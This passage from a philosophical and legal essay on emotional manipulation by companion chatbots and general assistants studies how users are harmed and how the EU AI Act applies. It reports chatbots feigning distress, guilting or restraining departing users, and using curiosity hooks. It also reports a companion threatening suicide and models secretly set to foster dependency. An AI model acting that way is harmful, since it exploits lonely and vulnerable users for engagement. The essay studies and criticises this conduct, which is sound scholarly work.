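Baron's account doesn't apply easily to the optimiser because it also requires the manipulator to have insufficient concern for the other person as an agent. Jessica Pepp and colleagues, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), point out that a machine's lack of concern arguably counts as insufficient only if the machine owed people some concern.

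Kate Manne goes a little further than Baron. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks don't pay her enough attention, and the presents make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but Manne thinks Joan may still be manipulating them. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

Like Joan, a product manager might sincerely tell colleagues that the wistful goodbye gives the chatbot personality, even though he would have dropped the line long ago if it had reduced the time users spent chatting. Manne's suggestion also means that a company can't clear itself just by pointing to a sincere policy against manipulation. But Joan's case is convincing because we can attribute a hidden motive to her, such as resentment. Manne thinks that without such a motive, conscious or unconscious, Joan's presents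 would probably not be manipulative. The optimiser has no such motive, and if everyone at the company was honestly thinking about something else, Manne's example doesn't show that anyone manipulated the 20 users.

### Carelessness about reasons

On Klenk's account of manipulation as negligence, influence is manipulative if the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it showed the other person no reason to do what the influencer wants. This doesn't require a hidden motive. Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends reminders. The reminders aren't manipulative if the designers send them to show users that they have reason to meditate, but they are if the designers would send them anyway because reminders increase use.

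The guilty goodbye clearly counts as manipulation by this test. A lonely user may well have reasons to go on talking, perhaps because the conversation is doing her good. But the developer's method would have kept the reply whether or not it helped her see those reasons. The account also covers the 980 users who left sooner, since it concerns how the developer tried to influence people, not whether they succeeded. In 2021, Klenk suggested that machines may be unable to influence us without manipulating us, because most of them can't grasp what a reason is. That is less obvious of current language models, which can explain a user's reasons to her quite well. But a model that can do this may still choose its replies by a score that doesn't take those reasons into account.

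Klenk's test counts too much as manipulation. Suppose the same optimiser finds that people stay longer when the app loads faster. The developer adopts the faster version to increase the time people spend on the app, and would have done so whether or not it revealed any reasons to them. By Klenk's definition, this is also manipulative. He accepts that many economic interactions will count, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. That is consistent, but then calling the goodbye manipulative doesn't explain why it is worse than a faster app. To explain that, we would have to mention the user's guilt or loneliness.

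### Manipulation in a looser sense

Pepp and colleagues ask whether machines can manipulate people, but leave open whether machines have intentions. They propose that a feature manipulates someone only if it is there partly because it tends to influence people in that way. They contrast this with a streak of mud on the pavement. Jane, who is superstitious about cracks, mistakes the mud for one and anxiously steps around it. The mud has affected her feelings and behaviour, but it hasn't manipulated her, because its tendency to frighten people is no part of the reason it looks like a crack.

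This condition works well for the invented example. Suppose a writer had put the wistful goodbye into the chatbot as a joke and nobody had measured its effect. The 20 lonely users would feel just as guilty, but the reply would be like the mud. Once the optimiser keeps the reply because of the extra minutes, it is there because of its effect on lonely people. The condition also fits Joan, whose presents aren't accidental either.

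Pepp and colleagues offer this only as a necessary condition and suggest combining it with an account of manipulative influence such as Barnhill's. The combined account distinguishes the goodbye from the faster app. Both exist because they keep people online, but only the goodbye does so through a faulty feeling, since a user wrongs nobody by saying goodnight to a chatbot.

One could object that this isn't what "manipulation" means. Pepp and colleagues discuss two replies. We could treat talk of manipulative machines as loose talk, as when we say a crime scene "suggests" a burglary. Or we could adopt the wider concept because it is more useful. They lean towards the second, partly because regulators could identify manipulative systems without guessing anyone's state of mind.

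In another chapter of the same book, Sven Nyholm stays closer to the ordinary meaning. He follows Baron in treating manipulativeness as a vice, and denies that current machines are the kind of agent that can have vices. But he thinks they can influence people in a "manipulation-like" way, just as a robot can smile without feeling anything. He also thinks people and machines can form teams that manipulate. A military robot may operate by itself for hours, but people gave it its goals, watch how it performs and decide whether to keep using it.

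By this description, the optimiser did most of the work of finding the goodbye, and the team manipulated the users. The description seems right, as long as "team" doesn't suggest that the optimiser shares the blame with the people who deployed it. If a farmer and his dog drive a neighbour's sheep off a cliff, the farmer is to blame.

### System, designer or company

The optimiser is the immediate cause, and the developer can correct it or switch it off, but it can't owe anyone an apology. The same is probably true of the chatbot, even if it can write out a plan for keeping a lonely user online. If such plans expressed real intentions, the case for calling the chatbot a manipulator would be stronger, but the company would still be responsible for releasing it and for rewarding what it did.

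The designers are responsible for what they chose and what they could have foreseen. The person who made total minutes the measure of success made the most important choice in the example, probably without thinking of it as a moral one. If a designer asks which users are staying longer and a manager tells them not to bother finding out, the designer is much less to blame than the manager.

Often, though, no single employee knows enough to be blamed. One person writes the test, another reads the average and a third approves the release, and each might have acted reasonably on what they knew. But the company has the records of who stayed and could have looked at them. It also sets the targets and keeps the profits, and only it can change how its employees divide the work. So most of the responsibility falls on the company, and that responsibility grows with every month the goodbye stays in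 use.

The company only has to notice that 2% of its users account for the entire gain, and then find out why before going any further. It doesn't need to know how each user feels, so it couldn't fairly object that finding out who is lonely would mean prying.

### Does exploitation need intent?

Philosophers traditionally define deceit as requiring intent. On this definition, if nobody meant the 20 users to believe that the chatbot would miss them, nobody deceived them, even if they believe it. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, whom Nyholm discusses, reject this definition for machines and say that a technology deceives people if using it gives them false beliefs. But then a stopped clock deceives people too, which suggests that deception without intent is a different and weaker charge.

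Exploitation seems to need less, because a company can gain unfairly from people's loneliness without having planned to. But it must need something, since Martin wouldn't have exploited Helen if he had called that evening by chance. Now suppose Martin uses a program that decides whom to call and when, and it has learned from past sales to call people just after a funeral in the family. Martin has never looked at how the program chooses and doesn't know that Helen is grieving, but the call is no longer a coincidence, because her grief is the reason the program chose her.

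We can reasonably say that Martin's business exploits widows, though Martin himself may not yet deserve much blame. This fits Goodin's view better than Wood's. An arrangement can take unfair advantage of people whatever its owner intends, but it is less clear that someone degrades a person by using a weakness he doesn't know about.

The invented chatbot is in the same position as Martin's program. The goodbye stays because lonely people find it hard to leave, and the company gets the extra minutes of use. Once the company sees where those minutes come from, it has to give them up or exploit its lonely users knowingly. This is true even if, as a defender of the company could insist, exploiting people means *taking* advantage of them, and one can't take advantage of something one hasn't noticed. Similarly, someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle has done nothing wrong, but he can't go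 on riding it once he finds out.

This also makes exploitation easier to investigate than deceit. To show that a company deceived its users, in the traditional sense, we have to find someone who meant them to believe something false, but we can show that it profits from loneliness by looking at who stays longer and why. A law can likewise cover a practice's effect as well as its objective. We would still have to decide whether the profit is unfair. If the 20 users stayed because talking for another 15 minutes left them less lonely, the company could reasonably say that it had served them well, but it would need better evidence of this than the extra time they spent.

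## Companion chatbots and the emotions of their users

Some real companion apps are much less subtle than the invented chatbot that kept 20 lonely users talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps. In each new conversation, they waited until the chatbot had replied to four messages, then sent an ordinary goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two people checked every reply for emotional manipulation.

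They found it in 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced none, so a chatbot can be friendly without trying to keep users from leaving.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments on American adults. The table gives each tactic's share of those replies, how long people stayed and how many messages they sent after receiving one, and how far people who read one said they would consider giving up the app.

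| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint (the chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm) | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
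| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The figure of 37.4% covers a wide range of behaviour. The most common tactic, "You're leaving already?", is something a polite host might say, and a stricter judge might not have counted it as manipulation. The figure also includes messages in which the chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm, which any judge would count.

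### Why people stayed

In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, picked a goodbye from a short list and received one of the replies. They could then press a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The effect on time spent ranged from 0.38 standard deviations for emotional neglect to 1.02 for the curiosity hook.

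The paper's headline claim that these replies increased engagement "by up to 14x" refers to the number of messages people sent after the curiosity hook. The multiple is so large partly because people who got the neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote back. The hook kept people in the conversation about 80 seconds longer.

The researchers also asked people how they had felt on reading the reply, and used statistics to estimate which feelings explained the effects. Curiosity explained much of the hook's effects. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because annoyed people sent a retort and then left. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Expecting to enjoy more conversation did not explain any of the effects. These explanations are less certain than the effects, because the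 researchers assigned the replies at random but could not assign the feelings.

Guilt didn't explain any of the effects either, even when the chatbot's replies seem written to cause it. The researchers had expected this, since people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago. Still, in 250 of the conversations that continued, about 43% of people replied courteously, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One person answered a string of pleas by telling the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

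In another experiment, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to need a bond between user and chatbot. It also did the company's reputation little harm. People who read an exchange that ended with the chatbot acting needy or trying to restrain the user were much more inclined to quit the app, but those who read the hook were not. A company that responded only to complaints would therefore drop the needy messages and keep the hook.

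People did rate the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. De Freitas (2026), in a webinar also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they think the chatbot is trying to manipulate them.

### Relationships that last for months

The paid participants talked to Jessie only once, so we can't learn much from them about people who have confided in the same chatbot for a year. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot in early adulthood, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats.

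Several participants described chatbots that asked to be looked after. When a student wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked the chatbot what was worrying it. Another participant said good morning and "I love you" to her companion every day, and it kept asking whether she meant it. She concluded that "deep down he was really insecure."

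Others found it hard to leave. One woman decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything." Another tried to break up with a companion that had become possessive and told her what to wear. It replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't a real person, but the message scared her so much that she is afraid to try such a relationship again. A third woman's companion would quarrel with her and block her. She used up her free daily messages trying to win it back, then had to pay for more.

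Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that exploit people's impulse to build and care for relationships, so that people serve the product's interests instead of their own. They conclude that companies design these systems to retain users, but interviews with users can't establish that. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide and based it on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from the character's description. The quarrels that ended at a paywall look more like a business strategy, but even those could be a side effect of an argumentative character and a message limit.

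The study also can't show how common this is, because it had 16 participants, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online. It does show that replies like those in the audit can matter a great deal to someone who has talked with a chatbot for months.

### The urge to give care

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, offers an explanation based on a distinction psychologists draw between the motives that make us seek comfort when we are distressed and those that make us give comfort when someone else is. Most products that console people use only the first. A chatbot that acts distressed also arouses the second, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need.

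De Freitas thinks this might most affect older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after, and that teenagers may also be especially susceptible. He also suggests that some users may see less of other people because they are giving their care to a chatbot, and not only because it meets their need for company.

This hypothesis predicts that pleas will work better on users who are more attached to the chatbot, but no experiment has tested this yet. The results with Jessie are compatible with it. "I need you" was the weakest of the five replies when it came from a stranger, whereas the student and the woman with the insecure companion tried to comfort their chatbots.

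### General assistants

People also form such relationships with assistants that aren't sold as companions. Chen and Hiniker's participants included users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), another study with 16 participants, deliberately recruited such users.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, in 1,000 scenarios. In 200 of these, a user confides in the assistant about an emotional problem. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, and a version of GPT-4o then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

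Emotional strategies, especially flattering feedback and encouraging dependency, were most frequent in the emotional-support scenarios. Emotional blackmail was rare, averaging below 1 point across all scenarios. Total manipulation scores were higher when users asked for advice on shopping, life plans or public issues than when they sought emotional support.

Simulated users held less to their own judgment when the emotional blackmail and encouragement of dependency were stronger. The correlations were strong (-0.81 and -0.73, respectively), but the same model judged both the manipulation and the resistance, and simulated users don't feel lonely. The study is therefore better evidence of what assistants write than of how their writing affects people.

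It also shows that a developer's instructions can change how a model treats its users. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect users' autonomy, its dependency score fell by 1.41 points and its emotional blackmail score by 1.03. When they gave it goals such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent, the scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. The same instructions hardly changed how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4, which suggests that training can make it harder for developers to use a model against its users.

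In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 adults in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, they secretly gave the model a goal, such as making the person depend on it. A participant might tell the model that she felt lonely and had no one to talk to. Before and after the conversation, she would rate from 0 to 100 how much she agreed that AI can provide emotional support.

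Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, some up and some down. Existing methods for detecting manipulation couldn't pick out the conversations that had changed people's beliefs most. Only a general score for persuasiveness was significantly related to the size of the change, and only weakly (a correlation of 0.14). An auditor who finds no manipulative tactics in a transcript therefore can't assume that the conversation had little influence. The study measured beliefs immediately after the conversation, however, so the changes may not have lasted.

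### What happens to users

Showing that chatbots keep people talking is easier than showing that this is bad for them. In a 2025 randomised trial, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic, not how long people used it, so heavy use may have been a cause of loneliness or a result of it. The randomised conditions had smaller and more mixed effects. Personal conversations, for example, left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. De Freitas points out that the trial also had no group that went without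 AI, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a study of Character.AI users in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*, has a similar limitation. According to Stanford University (2026), people who were more willing to share sensitive personal information with their companions tended to have lower well-being, although confiding in other people is usually associated with higher well-being. Intense use was also associated with poor well-being among people with few friends and relatives to turn to, most strongly if they had come to the chatbot mainly for companionship.

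The researchers suggest that confiding in a chatbot may do less good because the chatbot can't confide in return. That is plausible, but unhappy people also have more to confide and may have nobody else to tell. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) therefore goes further than a correlation justifies, even with the word "may."

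Following people over time helps a little in telling whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots for company seemed to lead to more loneliness. Both could be true, but something else, such as a divorce, might also have increased both a person's chatbot use and their loneliness.

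Experiments give better evidence about causes, and De Freitas reviews several. In one, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube. Participants felt this relief each day for a week, but it didn't accumulate from day to day. In another, texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. In a third, 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot made no overall difference to their loneliness or their relationships, and it was less habit-forming than the word games.

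Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 randomised trial in which a relationship with a chatbot took time and energy away from some participants' relationships with other people. The experiments support the claim that chatbots can briefly relieve loneliness, but they don't yet show whether years of use leave the typical lonely person better or worse off.

Averages may also hide a minority who are doing badly. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 users of Character.AI and Replika. They found signs of excessive emotional reliance in 63.2% of the conversations, though in only about a tenth of the users' messages. Harm was visible in 10.5% of the conversations. They stress that relying on a chatbot isn't itself a harm, and that people can feel affection for one without losing any well-being or autonomy.

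### Attachment and addiction

Journalists and researchers often describe heavy users as "attached" or "addicted", but both words have stricter meanings in psychology. A person is attached to someone if she wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, gains confidence from them to explore the world, and is upset when they are apart. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies and concluded that none had established either condition.

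De Freitas disagrees, arguing that users of companion chatbots show all four signs of attachment. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology they were asked about. But his evidence for the four signs comes from different studies, so it doesn't show that the same people have all of them. He also admits that the evidence is weakest for the claim that chatbots give people confidence to explore.

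The vulnerability account doesn't depend on who is right. A grieving widow can be vulnerable to a salesman she has never met, so a lonely user can be vulnerable to a chatbot without being attached or addicted to it.

### Feigned distress, guilt and curiosity

We can now apply the accounts of manipulation to four things a chatbot might do. The first three come from the studies. In the fourth, the chatbot is honest and lets users end the conversation, but its developer made it warm because warmth keeps lonely users talking.

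| Behaviour | Hidden-influence account | Trickery account | Pressure account | Vulnerability account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feigned distress | Manipulative if the user can't easily tell that it is staged | Manipulative | Manipulative if it makes leaving painful | Manipulative if it exploits loneliness or a need to care for someone |
| Guilt-inducing goodbye | Usually not, because it is obvious | Manipulative | Mildly manipulative, more so if the user has nobody else | Manipulative if it depends on users who can't shrug it off |
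| Curiosity hook | Often manipulative | Manipulative if there is nothing worth hearing | Not manipulative | Usually not |
| Honest warmth, chosen because lonely users stay | Only if the reason for it stays hidden | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative |

The case against feigned distress is strong on almost any account of manipulation. A user who believes the chatbot is distressed is mistaken. One who doesn't may still feel sorry for it, and her sympathy is unfitting if nothing is suffering. If a chatbot really did suffer at every goodbye, sympathy would be fitting, but a company that built it that way to keep users online would be like someone who makes a child cry so that passers-by will give money.

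The suicide threat adds pressure because, if the user believed it even slightly, she could leave only by accepting that she might cause a death. The threat resembles Mark's threat to hurt himself if Carola didn't eat his lunch, except that Mark, unlike the chatbot, could have meant it.

A chatbot's goodbye can induce guilt without mentioning the chatbot's feelings. "You're leaving already?" suggests only that the user is doing something slightly wrong. On the trickery account, the message is manipulative if the developer wants her to feel guilt she doesn't deserve. Most of the people who talked to Jessie apparently felt no guilt, so the attempt failed even when they stayed. Their 40 seconds of politeness were still misplaced, in the sense that there was nobody to offend, but the mistake was very small.

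The pressure in such a goodbye is also usually slight, because the user can close the app. Closing it is harder if she talks to no one else and the chatbot will be cold to her tomorrow. The companion that blocked its user after a quarrel did roughly what Daniel did when he sulked at Ruth.

The curiosity hook is the most effective of the three and the hardest to condemn, because friends also say "one more thing" and nobody minds if the thing is worth hearing. But a language model normally composes its next message only after the user replies, so the "one more thing" may not exist yet when it sends the hook. A developer who keeps the hook because people stay to find out, and doesn't care what they find out, is mildly tricking them.

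The hidden-influence account also fits the hook better than it fits guilt. Susser and colleagues claimed that people who notice an influence can allow for it. That seemed wrong about a mother's sighs, but it seems right about curiosity, since people who suspect manipulation are less likely to stay for the hook. The vulnerability account is less relevant here, because curiosity works on nearly everyone and usually does them no harm. It would apply if the developer aimed the hook at people who were struggling to put their phones down at night.

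### Honest warmth

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each offer a general assistant. Both assistants remind users that they are talking to an AI, never claim to have feelings, and answer a goodbye with "Good night." Each company compares a brisk version of its assistant with a warm one. The warm version asks how a user's job interview went and responds patiently to a long story about a difficult sister.

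Alder finds that the warm version makes little difference to most people, but adopts it because lonely users stay for 40 minutes an evening instead of 25. Birch adopts its warm version because it finds that lonely users feel less lonely after three months and see their friends slightly more often. By coincidence, the two assistants are identical. Nora, who is lonely, would have the same conversations with either.

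Neither assistant makes it unpleasant to leave, so the pressure account can't separate the two companies. The trickery account can't easily separate them either. Someone might object that Nora will feel cared for when nobody is caring for her. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists." But if that feeling is unfitting, it is just as unfitting in a Birch user. And neither company is trying to make Nora feel something that it thinks the facts don't warrant.

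Klenk's account seems to do better, because Alder would have kept the warm version whether or not it showed Nora any reason to go on talking, while Birch would have dropped that version if it hadn't helped her. But helping Nora is different from showing her reasons, so if Birch doesn't care whether she understands why the conversations are good for her, Klenk may have to say that Birch manipulates her too.

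Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test does distinguish Alder from Birch. Birch could happily announce that it made its assistant warm because people felt less lonely, but Alder would be embarrassed to announce that it did so because lonely people stay longest. Someone who holds that manipulation must be hidden can therefore object that Alder conceals its reason. But suppose Alder publishes the reason on its website and Nora reads it. She may well go on talking for 40 minutes, because she is still lonely and only the assistant asks about her sister. Alder would no longer be hiding its reason, but it would still be making money from the same people in the same way, much as Martin still took advantage of Helen after he told her why he had come.

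The vulnerability account distinguishes Alder from Birch without relying on concealment. Alder chose the warm version to gain from Nora's loneliness, while Birch chose it to ease her loneliness, even though Birch may earn just as much. If Nora makes friends and talks to the assistant for only ten minutes a week, Birch has achieved its aim, but Alder has lost one of its best users.

### Does Nora have a complaint?

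One could object that if the warm assistant helps Nora, she has no reason to mind why Alder chose it, since she gets exactly what she would get from Birch. A baker who cares only about money may sell the same bread as one who loves feeding people, and his customers have no complaint.

The comparison leaves out how little Alder knows. Alder measured only minutes, and the extra 15 minutes might have replaced a phone call from Nora to her sister. Birch looked for evidence that its assistant was good for lonely people, whereas Alder took a chance with them, so any good result would have been luck.

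The two assistants are also unlikely to stay identical. Suppose a new version is just as warm but sometimes asks whether Nora has told her sister any of this. Lonely users stay for 30 minutes instead of 40 and are less lonely by the spring. Birch will adopt this version, but Alder will reject it. From then on, Nora will be worse off with Alder, even though its assistant will still be honest and kind and let her leave whenever she likes.

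Before that happens, her complaint against Alder seems real but small. Alder has used her loneliness for its own purposes without finding out what this did to her, which is disrespectful even if it did her good. The complaint becomes much more serious once Alder rejects something that would help her because the company would lose ten minutes.

To discover this difference, an investigator would have to know what each company measured, which versions it rejected and why. Reading Nora's conversations would not be enough, because no sentence in them is false, hidden or unkind.

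### The users' defence

Many users would deny that anyone is exploiting them. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, pays $40 for an app whose companion talks as if it had grown up with the same family problems he did. He said it helps his mental health and is worth the money. Another participant felt lonely while travelling and sent her companion a photo of where she was. It recommended a nearby restaurant and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew the story was made up, but for a moment she no longer felt lonely.

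These stories shouldn't be dismissed as the testimony of addicts. In the study of Character.AI users, people who used the chatbot intensely and found it meaningful, or took pride in using it, scored well on measures of well-being. De Freitas cites a survey of about 1,000 student Replika users in which 3% said, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them thinking about suicide. Self-reports can't prove what would have happened otherwise, but it would be wrong to respond to people who say this with just a lecture about manipulation.

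The users' defence is a good reply to the trickery account. The woman with the holiday photo wasn't deceived about the restaurant. Readers cry over characters they know to be fictional, and few people would say that the novelist manipulates them in an objectionable way. If an adult knows what a companion is and chooses to enjoy it as if it were a person, it isn't obvious that her feelings are mistaken.

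It works less well against the vulnerability account, which doesn't depend on users being confused or the relationship being worthless. Nora can be right that her evenings with Alder's assistant are good for her and still object to a company that would prefer her to stay lonely.

A user's approval counts for more if she would still give it after learning how the company chose the assistant's manner, and for less if the assistant has spent a year agreeing with everything she says. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants began asking her companion chatbot for its judgment more often after it told her that giving up when things got hard was "a very smart thing to do."

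The defence does show that making the assistant cold would be a bad remedy. When Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app, users' posts on Reddit became sadder, and some users wrote as if they had lost a partner. De Freitas reports a milder reaction when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. If Alder abruptly switched to the brisk version, Nora would lose the conversations she values and be no less lonely. Alder could instead keep the assistant warm and start choosing new versions by whether users like Nora are doing better.

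## How law and developers' rules treat techniques and vulnerabilities

If Nora complained about Alder to a regulator, the regulator would first have to find a law that Alder had broken. The European Union prohibits manipulative techniques in one provision and the exploitation of vulnerabilities in another, dividing the subject much as philosophers do. California, New York and China have written rules specifically for companion chatbots, and the companies that build general assistants have written their own rules.

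### The two prohibitions in the EU's AI Act

Both prohibitions are in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating them. Two days after the prohibitions took effect, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret them. The Commission leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

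Article 5(1)(a) concerns techniques. A practice breaks it only if four conditions hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
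4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) replaces the second condition with a requirement that the system exploit a vulnerability people have because of "their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The system must still materially distort their behaviour and risk causing significant harm, but nobody has to show that it impaired their ability to make an informed decision because, according to the Commission, these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

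The first prohibition is close to the means accounts and the second to the vulnerability account. But Article 5(1)(a) covers open as well as hidden influence. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) extends it to people who notice the influence but can't control or resist it, like the son who knows what his mother's sighs are meant to do and still books the train.

The Commission doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. A technique qualifies if it "objectively" aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings in training, much as the chatbot did in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The prohibition doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions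 against significant harm. A court might read "purposefully" more narrowly, although the words "or the effect" in the third condition support the Commission's reading.

Unlike most of the philosophical accounts, both prohibitions have a harm condition. The Commission says the Act should stop AI from reducing people to "mere tools", a Kantian idea. Yet Article 5 allows a company to use people as tools if no significant harm is likely. If Martin had sold Helen her portrait at a fair price through an AI system, he would probably not have broken either prohibition, because she lost nothing serious.

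### Whether loneliness and grief count

Article 5(1)(b) covers any vulnerability, but only if it results from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Age includes childhood and old age. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment. The Commission takes a specific social or economic situation to mean a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty or an ethnic minority. Temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status may also qualify.

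The Commission excludes "grievances or loneliness that may be experienced by any person" from Article 5(1)(b), because they aren't specific to a social or economic situation. "Grievances" may be a clumsy word for grief. Even if it isn't, the same reasoning excludes grief, since anyone can lose a parent. So Article 5(1)(b) doesn't protect Tonya, Helen or Nora because of loneliness or grief alone.

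Some lonely people are covered for another reason. These may include a refugee who knows nobody in the country, or a man whose long-term depression has cut him off from his friends. But the vulnerability must be due to the listed condition. If a 40-year-old widow would have been as easy to sway that evening as Helen, who is 75, it is hard to argue that anyone exploited Helen's age.

The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). That helps a user whose chatbot feigns distress, but not Nora, because Alder's assistant uses no deceptive or obviously manipulative technique. The vulnerability account is most distinctive in cases like hers, where the assistant's words are honest and gentle, but the Act doesn't cover such cases when the vulnerability is ordinary loneliness.

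Two of the Commission's examples show how much then depends on harm. In the first, a companion app uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users emotionally dependent, which encourages "addiction-like behaviour" and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission presents this as the kind of psychological harm that Article 5(1)(a) is meant to prevent. In the second, a companion app is human-like and responds to emotion in order to be more appealing. It increases engagement but is lawful because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A regulator would need evidence of how months of use affect people to tell the two apps apart.

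One argument for keeping the list short is that nearly everyone is lonely at some time, so a ban on exploiting loneliness could reach dating apps, pubs and cruise lines. The Commission also favours reading the prohibitions narrowly, because violating them interferes the most with other people's freedom and leads to the highest fines.

### A chatbot that resists a goodbye

The invented chatbot answers "goodnight" with "Oh. I thought we had the whole evening." An adult user feels guilty and stays for another 15 minutes.

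A regulator could probably establish the technique, since the optimiser kept the reply because of its effect and the user's awareness of it is no defence. Material distortion would be harder to establish. The Commission borrows a test from consumer law that considers the average member of the group the system affects, and the average user of this chatbot was annoyed and left sooner. But the Commission also allows regulators to consider individuals when manipulation is personalised or mainly affects a vulnerable group, so the company couldn't rely on the 980 users whom the reply didn't sway.

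The case would most likely fail on harm, because losing fifteen minutes is trivial. If the same thing happened every night for a year, the user might lose a good deal of sleep and see less of her friends, and the Commission counts duration and cumulative effects. Even then, the regulator would have to show that the goodbyes plausibly caused this harm. A companion that threatens suicide when its user tries to leave would make a much stronger case, because it can cause serious distress at once.

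If the user is 14, both prohibitions may apply, and Article 5(1)(b) is the easier one to use. The regulator does not have to prove that the goodbye impaired an informed decision, and the Commission says that harm tolerable for adults may be significant for children. One of its examples is a human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and "manipulates engagement time".

The company's knowledge can matter too. The Commission says that a system which disadvantages poor people only because of accidental bias doesn't automatically exploit them, but that it does if the provider knows the system unlawfully discriminates against them, is aware that significant harm is likely to follow, and does nothing. This resembles the earlier argument about the company that discovers that all its extra minutes come from lonely users, except that the Commission requires significant harm and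 a listed group.

### Misfortune and aggressive selling

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects consumers from unfair practices by traders, whether or not the traders use AI. It forbids aggressive practices and misleading ones, including presenting true information in a deceptive way. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change their decision.

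A court deciding whether a trader has done this considers, among other things, whether he knew of a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement and exploited it. Bereavement easily fits this description. The directive therefore comes closer than Article 5(1)(b) to describing what Martin did to Helen. The European Commission also points out that consumer law does not require significant harm.

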